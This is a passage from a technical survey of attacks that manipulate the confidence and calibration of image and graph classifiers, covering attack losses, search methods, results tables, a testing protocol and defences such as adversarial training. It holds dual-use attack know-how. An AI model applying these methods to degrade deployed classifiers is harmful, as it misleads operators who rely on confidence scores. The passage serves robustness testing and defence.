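| 0.0005 | 76.0% | 0.269 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 76.0% | 0.555 | 0.72 |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AURC would equal the error rate, 0.240. The AURC is highest when every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every correct one. With error rate $e$, the selective risk is then 1 until the user has accepted a share $e$ of the predictions, and $e/s$ at any larger share $s$. The average is $e+e\ln(1/e)$, or 0.582 here. At $\varepsilon=0.005$, the attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking. For another network, EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the most confident 20 percent of predictions were wrong.

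A limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels. The two smaller limits are well below one level, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round most of the change away. The results at those two limits apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network.

In the black-box version, the attacker reads only the target's labels and computes gradients on an ensemble of ten other ResNet-50s. At $\varepsilon=0.005$, the attack raised the AURC of the target ResNet-50 to 0.437. The AURC of EfficientNet-B0, whose architecture differs from the ensemble's, rose from 0.069 to 0.185.

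Other ways of estimating confidence were vulnerable too. SelectiveNet has a separate output for rejecting inputs. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the inputs it accepted rose from 0.7 to 8.3 percent when the attack targeted the softmax confidence, and to 7.7 percent when it targeted the rejection output. Averaging ten ResNet-50s helped against very small changes, with an AURC of 0.134 at $\varepsilon=0.0005$ compared with 0.269 for a single network. At $\varepsilon=0.005$, the AURC of the averaged networks rose to 0.511.

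### Four forms of attack

ACE targets the ranking of predictions, so it can damage a confidence score even when nobody interprets the score as a probability. Two later papers separated its two directions, lowering and raising confidence, and shifted the focus to calibration. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), from Ledda's group, defined underconfidence and overconfidence attacks on both correct and incorrect predictions, but implemented only the overconfidence attack. Obadinma and colleagues implemented both attacks in 2024, added two combinations of them, and measured the effect on ECE and KS error.

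With $p_j$ as the probability of class $j$ on the altered input, their two basic attacks minimise

$$L_{\text{under}}=p_k-\max_{j\ne k}p_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{over}}=1-p_k .$$

The search keeps a change only if it lowers the loss and the label is still $k$. It stops once the loss is below 0.01 or it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

The underconfidence loss measures only the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With three classes, probabilities of 0.505, 0.495 and 0 give a loss of 0.01, and so do 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, although the confidence is much lower in the second case. The attack therefore tends to stop at a near-tie between the top classes, where the confidence may still be well above its minimum of $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

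Ledda and colleagues use a loss that aims for the minimum:

$$-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j .$$

It is lowest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The formula doesn't include the label constraint, so a tester has to add that check. (The general definition printed in their paper also swaps the two attacks, pairing overconfidence with maximum uncertainty.)

The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones, as ACE does, so it needs true labels. The random confidence attack needs no true labels. It draws a target confidence between $1/K$ and 1 for each input and moves the model's confidence towards it. The resulting confidences look less extreme but carry little information.

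Researchers have since applied the idea to other settings. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates images that a network classifies correctly but with low confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) attacks the calibration of graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked data. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) steers the confidence of models that answer questions about images.

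### How the search works

Gradient-based search requires access to the model's weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the total change to the size limit, and repeats from the new image. Large steps easily flip the label, so Obadinma and colleagues randomly dropped part of each update, at a rate of 0.95 for underconfidence attacks and 0.2 for overconfidence attacks.

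Query-based search needs only the model's output probabilities. They used Square Attack, which changes the pixels inside a randomly placed square by nearly the maximum allowed amount and then queries the model. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and the label is the same, and otherwise discards it. They removed the original algorithm's initial pattern over the whole image because it often changed the label.

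### The worst possible calibration error

Inside a bin, errors in opposite directions can only cancel, so ECE is never larger than the average of $|c_i-z_i|$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For a correct prediction, this difference is at most $1-1/K$, because the top class always has a probability of at least $1/K$. For a wrong prediction, it is at most 1. If the accuracy is $q$, then

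$$\mathrm{ECE}\le q\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK .$$

A perfect maximum miscalibration attack would reach this limit on calibration error by giving every correct prediction a confidence of $1/K$ and every wrong one a confidence of 1. With many classes, the limit is close to 1. For a two-class model that is 90 percent accurate, the limit is only 0.55, because confidence can't fall below one half.

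Obadinma and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They used the query-based search with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 iterations. The table shows ECE averaged over three training runs, with the upper limit $1-q/K$ in the last column.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random | Limit |
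|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 | 0.991 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.990 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.977 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 | 0.991 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 | 0.990 |
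| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 | 0.978 |

On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606, using an average of about 73 queries per image. This is a severe loss of calibration, but well below the limit of 0.991.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the number of iterations. For CIFAR-100, the underconfidence loss explains it better, because they also found that ECE levels off after about 500 iterations. At a near-tie, the loss guarantees only that confidence is at most 0.505. If every attack on this ResNet-50 brought confidence down to 0.505 or less, the ECE would be at least $0.881\times0.495+0.119\times0.99=0.55$. The measured value is slightly higher. But on Caltech-101, the ResNet-50's mean confidence after the attack was still 0.618, so many searches there must have ended before reaching a tie.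 An attack with the uniform-target loss could come closer to the limit.

Model size made no consistent difference to calibration error under attack on CIFAR-100. The maximum attack left a small ResNet-18 with an ECE of 0.531 and a large ResNet-152 with 0.539, although attacking larger models generally took more queries. Training on data with very unequal class sizes made both ResNets and ViTs more vulnerable.

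The $\ell_2$ attacks did less damage, raising the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.496 on CIFAR-100 and to only 0.143 on Caltech-101. They also had a tighter limit, 5.0. The images had 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.05 in every value has a Euclidean length of about 19.

### More knowledge, weaker attack

The white-box attack often did less damage than the black-box one. On CIFAR-100, ten steps of PGD raised the ResNet-50's ECE to only 0.187. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the steps with the largest effect on confidence are also the most likely to flip the label, so their method must discard them.

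This result shows that a tester who tries only one gradient method can badly underestimate the damage. It does not mean that a model is safer against attackers who know its weights, because they can also run the query-based search. ACE gets strong results from a single gradient step because it shrinks the step until the predicted label stays the same.

An attacker without access to the target can build the attack on a different model, but this is less effective. Underconfidence attacks built on a ViT raised the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.051 to 0.104 with the query-based search and to 0.196 with PGD.

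The label constraint also applies only to the model the attacker runs the search on. When Obadinma and colleagues tested the same PGD attack on the averaged predictions of a ViT and a ResNet, mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but the KS error was only 0.014. The KS error is at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so accuracy must also have fallen to about 0.64. The attack therefore changed many of the ensemble's labels, and an accuracy monitor would have detected the drop.

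### Lowering and raising confidence

Lowering confidence usually takes fewer queries than raising it by the same amount. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images on which a ResNet-50's confidence was close to 0.80 or 0.90 and tried to raise or lower it by 0.10. From 0.80, lowering it took 6.5 queries on average and raising it took 9.8. From 0.90, lowering it took 8.5 on average and raising it took 36.5.

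The softmax function accounts for part of this difference. The attacker's changes act on the logits, so to change the confidence $z$, the attacker must shift the log-odds, $\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, which is the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits.

| Change in confidence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.81 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | −0.81 |
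| 0.90 to 0.99 | +2.40 |

From 0.80, raising confidence takes a logit change 1.5 times as large as lowering it does, which matches the ratio of the query counts. From 0.90, raising it takes three times as large a change, and the search took four times as many queries. Reaching a confidence of exactly 1 would require an infinite change. Lowering confidence is probably also easier because only one rival class has to gain probability, whereas raising it requires the rivals' combined probability to fall.

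The gap was much larger for the ViT. Starting from a confidence of 0.90, attacks took 20 queries to lower confidence and 884 to raise it. The 884 figure is unreliable because the mean and median are identical, which suggests that hardly any of those attacks finished.

Overconfidence attacks barely change the ECE of an accurate model. If they push every confidence to 1, the ECE equals the error rate, $1-q$. For the ResNet-50, the error rate is 0.119 on CIFAR-100 and 0.028 on GTSRB, and the measured ECE under attack was 0.124 and 0.029, respectively. The attack can even improve the ECE of a model that was underconfident, as it did for the ViT on Caltech-101.

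An attack can cause a serious failure while changing ECE only slightly. After the overconfidence attack, the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.996 but was wrong on about 12 percent of images. A rule that sends predictions with confidence below 0.9 to a person would now miss nearly all of those mistakes.

### Detecting the attacks

Attack detectors check inputs for signs of tampering. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on the ResNet-50. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares an input's internal activations with those of its neighbours, Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations lie from those typical of a class, and SpectralDefense analyses the image's spatial frequencies.

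The table shows each detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 for query-based attacks. AUROC here measures how reliably a detector scores attacked images as more suspicious than clean ones.

| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 0.716 |

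Although detection failed in some other cases, gradient-based attacks on the traffic signs were still easy to detect, and SpectralDefense detected the maximum miscalibration version with an AUROC of 0.990. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction did not help detect attacks because they hardly changed under attack.

A simpler check is to track the model's mean confidence, which requires no true labels. The underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 lowered the mean from 0.916 to 0.465, a drop that any operator plotting it would notice. But if the attacker altered only one input in a hundred, the mean would fall by less than 0.005. The overconfidence attack on traffic signs altered every image but raised the mean only from 0.980 to 0.998.

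### A test protocol

A developer who has trained a model with a calibration term can test it as follows.

1. **Choose enough images.** A sample of 500 traffic signs contains only about 14 errors at 97.2 percent accuracy, too few to show what happens to wrong predictions. If queries are expensive, attack every error in a larger test set along with a random sample of the correct predictions, and reweight the results.

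2. **Run the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks on every image, and save both confidences.** The maximum miscalibration result then needs no further queries, because it combines the lowest confidence reached on each correct prediction with the highest reached on each wrong one. The random attack can only produce values between these two extremes. For underconfidence, try both the runner-up loss and the uniform-target loss.

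3. **Use more than one kind of search and keep the worst result for each image.** Ledda and colleagues ran 150 gradient steps, by which point the losses had settled. One of their 23 models scarcely changed under attack, but they marked its result as unreliable because its architecture can obscure the gradients on which the attack depends. A query-based search, or an attack built on another model, guards against this kind of false reassurance.

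4. **Vary the budget.** Reasonable $\ell_\infty$ limits for images are 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 0.05, with 100, 500 and 1,000 queries at each. Damage rises steeply at small limits and then levels off, so a single large budget can make two models look equally weak when one of them withstands small changes better.

5. **Attack the confidence that users will see.** If the deployed system applies temperature scaling, the attack should target the scaled probabilities. Confirm afterwards that every label is unchanged, and count the images on which the search failed to move confidence.

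6. **Test a baseline in the same way.** The natural choice is the same network trained with plain cross-entropy and temperature scaled. Obadinma and colleagues found that DCA and another training method, SAM, left networks about as vulnerable as ordinary training did, so good calibration on clean data is no substitute for this comparison.

ECE and KS error belong in the results, but other measures should accompany them. The signed gap, accuracy minus mean confidence, distinguishes underconfidence from overconfidence. It can't replace ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel. After the maximum attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, for example, the signed gap was 0.38 and the ECE was 0.61. Ledda and colleagues also report the uncertainty span, which is the entropy of a prediction after an underconfidence attack minus its entropy after an overconfidence attack, averaged over images. It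 measures the range over which an attacker can move the model's uncertainty, whether the aim is to raise or lower it.

The Brier score under attack combines both directions without cancellation. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest confidences that the attacks reached on image $i$, it is

$$\frac1n\left[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\right].$$

Emde and colleagues use the same expression with proven bounds in place of $l_i$ and $u_i$. When the values come from a search instead, the expression underestimates the worst case if the search misses a stronger perturbation.

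The AURC shows how well confidence still ranks correct predictions above wrong ones after the attack. If a system already has a confidence threshold, two more figures measure the attack's practical effect: the share of correct predictions that fall below the threshold and go to a person for review, and the share of wrong predictions that rise above it and are accepted without review. With any threshold above 0.505, every image that the underconfidence attack brings to a near-tie goes to review.

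## What happens when models trained for calibration are attacked

The limited evidence available suggests that calibration training gives image classifiers little protection against confidence attacks. Obadinma and colleagues trained networks with DCA, the term that penalises the gap between a batch's mean confidence and its accuracy, and ran the maximum miscalibration attack on them. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the attack raised ECE from 0.049 to 0.604, almost the same as for the network trained with plain cross-entropy.

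### DCA, SAM and temperature scaling under attack

The comparison also covers temperature scaling and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to improve accuracy on new data. SAM looks for weights $w$ at which the loss $L$ stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L(w+e).$$

Each training step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This favors weights around which the loss is flat, and Obadinma and colleagues thought that such a network might be harder to attack. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that SAM counteracts overconfidence by implicitly raising the entropy of the predictions, even though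 it doesn't measure calibration.

All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The DCA term had a weight of 10, as its inventors recommend, and SAM used $\rho=0.05$. The attack was the query-based search described earlier, with the same settings. The table shows ECE before and after the attack.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | DCA | SAM | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
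| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.049 → 0.604 | 0.033 → 0.609 | 0.034 → 0.643 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.038 → 0.418 | 0.051 → 0.429 | 0.014 → 0.347 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.019 → 0.419 | 0.018 → 0.389 | 0.012 → 0.384 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 → 0.616 | 0.024 → 0.565 | 0.072 → 0.607 | 0.014 → 0.568 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.137 → 0.415 | 0.039 → 0.345 | 0.170 → 0.459 | 0.030 → 0.313 |

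For the ViT on traffic signs (GTSRB), ECE after the attack was 0.519 with cross-entropy, 0.506 with DCA, 0.505 with SAM and 0.463 with temperature scaling.

DCA ended with a lower ECE than cross-entropy in five of the six cases, but the differences were small compared with the damage from the attack. The largest differences, both for the ViT, were 0.070 on Caltech-101 and 0.051 on CIFAR-100. The cross-entropy figures are averages of three training runs. The other figures probably come from one run each, because every accuracy reported with them is a multiple of 0.002, as it would be for a single model tested on 500 images. Across the three cross-entropy runs, the standard deviation of the ViT's ECE after the attack was 0.036 on Caltech-101 and 0.003 on CIFAR-100. Chance could therefore explain much of DCA's improvement on Caltech-101, but probably not its improvement on CIFAR-100.

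DCA's gains on the ViTs probably come from higher starting confidence rather than from making confidence harder to move. Both ViTs were underconfident when trained with cross-entropy, with mean confidence of 0.882 against accuracy of 0.935 on CIFAR-100, and 0.825 against 0.961 on Caltech-101. Most of their predictions were correct, so the attack mainly lowered confidence, and a network that starts with higher confidence can end with higher confidence. Temperature scaling makes the same correction without changing the weights, and it did about as well as DCA on CIFAR-100 and better on Caltech-101.

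SAM's results fit the finding that it raises entropy. On clean images, it improved the calibration of the CIFAR-100 and GTSRB ResNets, which had been overconfident, but worsened that of the other three networks in the table, which had been underconfident. After the attack, both Caltech-101 networks had a higher ECE with SAM than with cross-entropy.

### Why a calibration term leaves confidence easy to move

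DCA depends only on the confidence and correctness of predictions for unaltered training images. It does not measure how much confidence changes when an image changes slightly.

Suppose a two-class network gives an image logits of 4 and 0. The margin $m$ between them is 4, and the confidence is

$$z=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}=0.982 .$$

An attack that reduces the margin from 4 to 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.622. The label stays the same because the margin is still positive.

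If the network gets 98.2 percent of such images right, it is perfectly calibrated before the attack. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers its confidence to 0.622 on the correct predictions. On the wrong ones it adds 3.5 to the margin, which raises confidence to 0.999. The ECE is then

$$0.982\times(1-0.622)+0.018\times0.999=0.39 .$$

How much of the margin the attacker can remove depends on the network's slope around the image. For a small $\ell_\infty$ limit $\varepsilon$, it is approximately

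$$\varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}\right| ,$$

where $x_j$ are the pixel values. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a slope (the value of the sum) of 70 lets the attacker remove 3.5. If another network gave the same predictions on clean images but had a slope of 10, the attacker could remove only 0.5, and confidence would fall only to 0.971.

These two networks have identical clean predictions, so they have the same DCA, MMCE, soft-binned ECE and ESD. No term that depends only on clean predictions can favour the network that resists the attack. Correcting a term's estimator bias doesn't change this. DCA's bias was about 0.03 in the earlier example with batches of 128, while the attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 raised ECE by about 0.55.

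A calibration term could still change the slope as a side effect of training. But smaller logits alone don't make the attack harder. Halving all the logits halves both the margin and the slope, so the attacker needs the same change to the image to make the two classes' logits equal.

SAM tests the loss under changes to the weights, whereas the attack changes the pixels. A change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect on one image as a change to its pixels, but SAM applies one weight change to a whole batch, while the attacker chooses a different pixel change for each image. The changes also differ greatly in size, although both settings are 0.05. In SAM, 0.05 is the Euclidean length of the change across all the weights, about 25 million in a ResNet-50. In the attack, every pixel value can change by 0.05, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of about 19.

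### Why temperature scaling doesn't help much either

In the two-class example, the decision boundary is where the two logits are equal. Dividing both by the same temperature $T$ leaves them equal at the same inputs, so the boundary doesn't move. The table shows the example at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Before the attack | After losing 3.5 of the margin | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
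| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.562 | 0.5 |

A temperature below one keeps the model's confidence higher if the attack stops short of the decision boundary. But an attacker who can get very close to the boundary lowers confidence to about 0.5 at any temperature.

With many classes, a temperature above one can increase the damage. Suppose an attack on a 100-class network leaves the top two classes with logits of 8 and the other 98 with logits of 0. Confidence is 0.49 at $T=1$ and 0.40 at $T=1.5$, because the higher temperature gives more probability to the other 98 classes.

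This explains most of the temperature-scaling results. The CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 was overconfident, so scaling lowered its confidence, and its ECE after the attack was 0.037 higher than without scaling. The four underconfident networks needed a temperature below one, and their ECE after the attack was lower than without scaling. The exception is the ResNet-50 on traffic signs, which was slightly overconfident but had an ECE 0.023 lower with scaling.

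Obadinma and colleagues also tried choosing a separate temperature for each image. They fitted one temperature each for clean images, images from underconfidence attacks and images from overconfidence attacks, then trained a regression to predict the right temperature from the network's internal features. This method had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling in five of the six cases, but by at most 0.041. They attribute the small gain partly to the difficulty of recognising which attack was applied to an image.

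### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph of linked items by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. In fraud detection, for example, the nodes can be bank accounts and the links transactions. A fraudster can't easily change an account's age but can make new transactions, so the attacker in *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adds or removes links at the target node to change the model's confidence in that node's label.

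The simplest version of the attack, which the paper calls naive, uses the runner-up loss of Obadinma and colleagues. It computes how altering each possible link would change the loss, alters the most effective one and repeats. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker can't take a smaller step when a change goes too far, and altering one link can flip the label and end the attack.

The full attack makes four changes:

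- It aims for equal probabilities across all classes instead of a tie between the top two.
- It estimates how each link would change the gap between the top two probabilities, and gives a lower score to links likely to flip the label.
- If the label flips anyway, it switches to a loss that restores the original one.
- It keeps several altered graphs at each step and extends all of them, a method called beam search.

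In a test on 100 nodes, the full attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. The naive attack succeeded on 76 nodes and lowered it by 0.29. Altering links at random lowered it by 0.24, so these networks' confidence drops substantially even without a careful search.

The next table lists clean ECE, then ECE under the naive and full underconfidence attacks, in that order. CaGCN adjusts each node's confidence using its neighbours' confidence. DCGC gives more weight to more informative links. The four datasets are citation networks of scientific papers.

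| Dataset | Temperature scaling | CaGCN | DCGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 / 0.048 / 0.089 | 0.019 / 0.052 / 0.108 | 0.047 / 0.028 / 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 / 0.041 / 0.069 | 0.019 / 0.041 / 0.095 | 0.018 / 0.028 / 0.030 |
| PubMed | 0.055 / 0.074 / 0.135 | 0.130 / 0.052 / 0.152 | 0.055 / 0.062 / 0.065 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 / 0.065 / 0.100 | 0.034 / 0.041 / 0.113 | 0.054 / 0.060 / 0.058 |

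A low ECE after a weak attack doesn't prove that a model resists attacks. On PubMed, the naive attack lowered CaGCN's ECE from 0.130 to 0.052, probably because the model had been overconfident and the attack corrected it. The full attack raised ECE to 0.152.

DCGC was the most robust. The full attack raised its ECE by at most 0.012 on these datasets, and the overconfidence attack didn't raise it on any of them. When the attacker could alter more links, DCGC's ECE levelled off, while calibration worsened the most with temperature scaling.

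The paper recommends methods that use the structure of the graph, but using it can't fully explain DCGC's result, because CaGCN also does so and had the highest ECE of the three under the full attack. DCGC may give the attacker's links little weight, or its gradients may lead the attack, which relies on them, to choose ineffective links. Testing DCGC against random changes and a query-based search would help to tell these explanations apart.

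The study is only indirectly relevant to calibration terms, because all nine methods it attacks calibrate a network after training. It mentions GCL, a training loss for graph networks that adds a calibration term to cross-entropy, but does not test it.

### Does higher accuracy make a model more vulnerable?

*The Confidence Trap* also argues that more accurate models are more vulnerable to calibration attacks. For a model with accuracy $a$ on $K$ classes, its theorem gives the ECE after perfect attacks as

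$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{over}}=\frac{(K-2)a+1}{K},\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{under}}=a-\frac1K .$$

The underconfidence formula is right for the usual ECE, which covers only the top prediction. If every confidence is $1/K$ and the accuracy is $a$, the gap is $a-1/K$.

The overconfidence formula is wrong. As shown earlier, the ECE after a perfect overconfidence attack is the error rate, $1-a$, which falls as accuracy rises. With seven classes and an accuracy of 0.9, the theorem gives 0.79, but the correct value is 0.10. For a model that is always right, the theorem gives 0.86, but the correct value is 0 because a confidence of 1 is then perfectly calibrated.

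The proof measures the error for each class incorrectly. Among the nodes to which the network gives class $k$ a probability of zero, it counts the correct predictions of other classes, when it should count the nodes that belong to class $k$. Under the paper's class-wise definition, each wrong prediction contributes twice, once to the error of the predicted class and once to that of the true class. The correct result is therefore $2(1-a)/K$, or 0.03 in the example. The measured ECEs under the overconfidence attack ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, far below what the theorem predicts for an accurate model.

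The worst-case ECE under a maximum miscalibration attack, $1-a/K$, also falls slightly as accuracy rises. With seven classes, it is 0.90 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.87 at 0.9. Underconfidence attacks can harm calibration more in accurate models, but these models aren't more vulnerable to confidence attacks in general.

The class-wise definition may also explain why the ECEs for graph networks are so much lower than those for images. Moving 0.36 of probability from the predicted class to the others adds at most $2\times0.36/7$, or about 0.10, to a class-wise ECE with seven classes. This bound is close to the ECEs for Cora under the full attack. If the graph experiments used this definition, their ECEs can't be compared directly with the 0.6 that Obadinma and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100.

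### Attacks on the training itself

An attacker who takes part in training can damage calibration without altering any inputs. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin et al., 2026) describes an attacker who controls some of the devices and divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$ when training on those devices. Everyone else uses the model without that division.

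Suppose training on a two-class problem settles where the margin divided by $\tau$ is 4. With $\tau=2$, the actual margin is 8 and users see a confidence of 0.9997. With $\tau=0.5$, the actual margin is 2 and they see 0.881. An untampered device would have produced 0.982. The division also multiplies the gradient by $1/\tau$, so the attacker scales the learning rate by $\tau$ to keep the updates looking normal.

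On CIFAR-100, this attack increased calibration error by 145 percent and changed accuracy by less than 2 percent. It still worked when Lee and colleagues calibrated the model after training. They point out that such calibration is difficult in this setting because each device has only a small, unrepresentative validation set.

### Gaps in the evidence

The direct evidence on calibration terms is limited to DCA, since SAM is not a calibration term. Obadinma and colleagues tested DCA at a single weight, combined with cross-entropy, on pretrained networks fine-tuned for 5 to 15 epochs. On the three ResNets, DCA changed clean ECE by no more than 0.003, so those results are weak evidence about how attacks affect a network that the term has made better calibrated. The ViTs on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 are more informative because DCA had cut their clean ECE by more than half, yet the attack still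 raised ECE to 0.565 and 0.345, respectively.

The attack's large size limit may also have hidden differences between networks. Query counts give a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Attacking the ViT took an average of 105 queries per image with cross-entropy, 118 with temperature scaling and 126 with DCA. For the ResNet-50, DCA reduced the average from 73 to 68. Tests with smaller limits would show more clearly whether DCA slows the attack.

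No one seems to have published a test of a label-preserving attack on networks trained with label smoothing, focal loss or MMCE. The same may be true for networks trained with bias-corrected terms such as ESD, though that is less certain. Obadinma and colleagues discuss MMCE and mixup as calibration methods but do not attack networks trained with either.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary adversarial attacks, which try to change the predicted label. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found that label smoothing improved accuracy under several such attacks on small image datasets. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) confirms that smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks, but concludes that this robustness is unstable and other attacks can overcome it. A confidence attack on a smoothed network should therefore include a query-based search.

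The outcome of such a test is hard to predict. Label smoothing limits the margin on training images, while plain cross-entropy keeps increasing it. A smaller margin makes the attack easier only if the slope does not shrink with it. A regulariser that leaves the network underconfident may help against overconfidence attacks, as Ledda and colleagues found that underconfidence did in adversarially trained networks. But an underconfidence attack would then start from confidence that is already too low.

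These attacks may also work less well outside the laboratory. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker may not get the necessary probabilities from a service that rounds its outputs or limits queries. For images captured by a camera, sensor noise and compression can weaken a carefully chosen change. The post-attack ECEs in this section come from attacks that faced none of these obstacles.

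## Hardening a model and bounding the damage

A model's confidence is hard to attack only if small changes to the input cause small changes in the output. DCA and SAM don't train networks for that, and neither gave much protection. Adversarial training does, by attacking the training images and teaching the network to classify them correctly anyway. Other defences leave the network as it is and adjust its output. Certification puts an upper bound on the damage that any attack of a given size can do, though it doesn't stop attacks.

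### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; E\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. For each image in the batch, the algorithm takes several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a change that raises the loss. The outer minimum is the usual training step, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each batch needs a new attack because the network keeps changing. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

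The inner attack makes the true class less likely without enforcing the label constraint, so this training targets attacks that change labels. Ledda and colleagues asked whether it also protects confidence.

### Why adversarial training might protect confidence

Their argument starts with a two-class problem. Suppose images of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$, and an attacker can always lower the probability of the labelled class by $\beta$. If the network gives class A a probability of $\alpha$ on the unaltered image, the average loss under attack is

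$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction,

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the network's confidence is 0.82. It would be 0.9 without an attacker, so adversarial training makes the network less confident than the data warrant.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training narrows the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach. In a two-class problem, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that keeps attacked images away from the boundary also limits underconfidence attacks. Overconfidence attacks start from a lower confidence and must raise it further.

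But low starting confidence is not enough to narrow the span. Suppose an attacker can change the margin between two logits by 2 in either direction. If the margin starts at 4, the entropy can range from 0.02 to 0.37, a span of 0.35. If a less confident network starts at 2, its entropy can range from 0.09 to 0.69, a wider span of 0.60. To narrow the span, training has to reduce how far the attacker can move the margin. Adversarial training aims to do this, but the theorem takes the attacker's strength as given.

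The argument about underconfidence attacks is also weaker when there are many classes. With ten classes, a prediction that gives 0.30 to the top class and splits the rest equally has an entropy of 2.15, close to the maximum of 2.30. Its label is still far from changing, so a model that resists label changes can still be highly uncertain. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

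### Uncertainty attacks on RobustBench models

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks by their resistance to label attacks. Ledda and colleagues ran underconfidence and overconfidence attacks on 15 of its CIFAR-10 networks and 8 of its ImageNet networks, using 8,000 images from each dataset. They limited the perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

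The table shows six of the networks. "Robust accuracy" is accuracy under label attacks of the same size. The last column gives accuracy minus confidence after the underconfidence attack, without an attack, and after the overconfidence attack. Positive values mean underconfidence.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.44 / 0.39 / 0.29 |
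| CIFAR-10, Peng WideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.22 / 0.09 / −0.06 |
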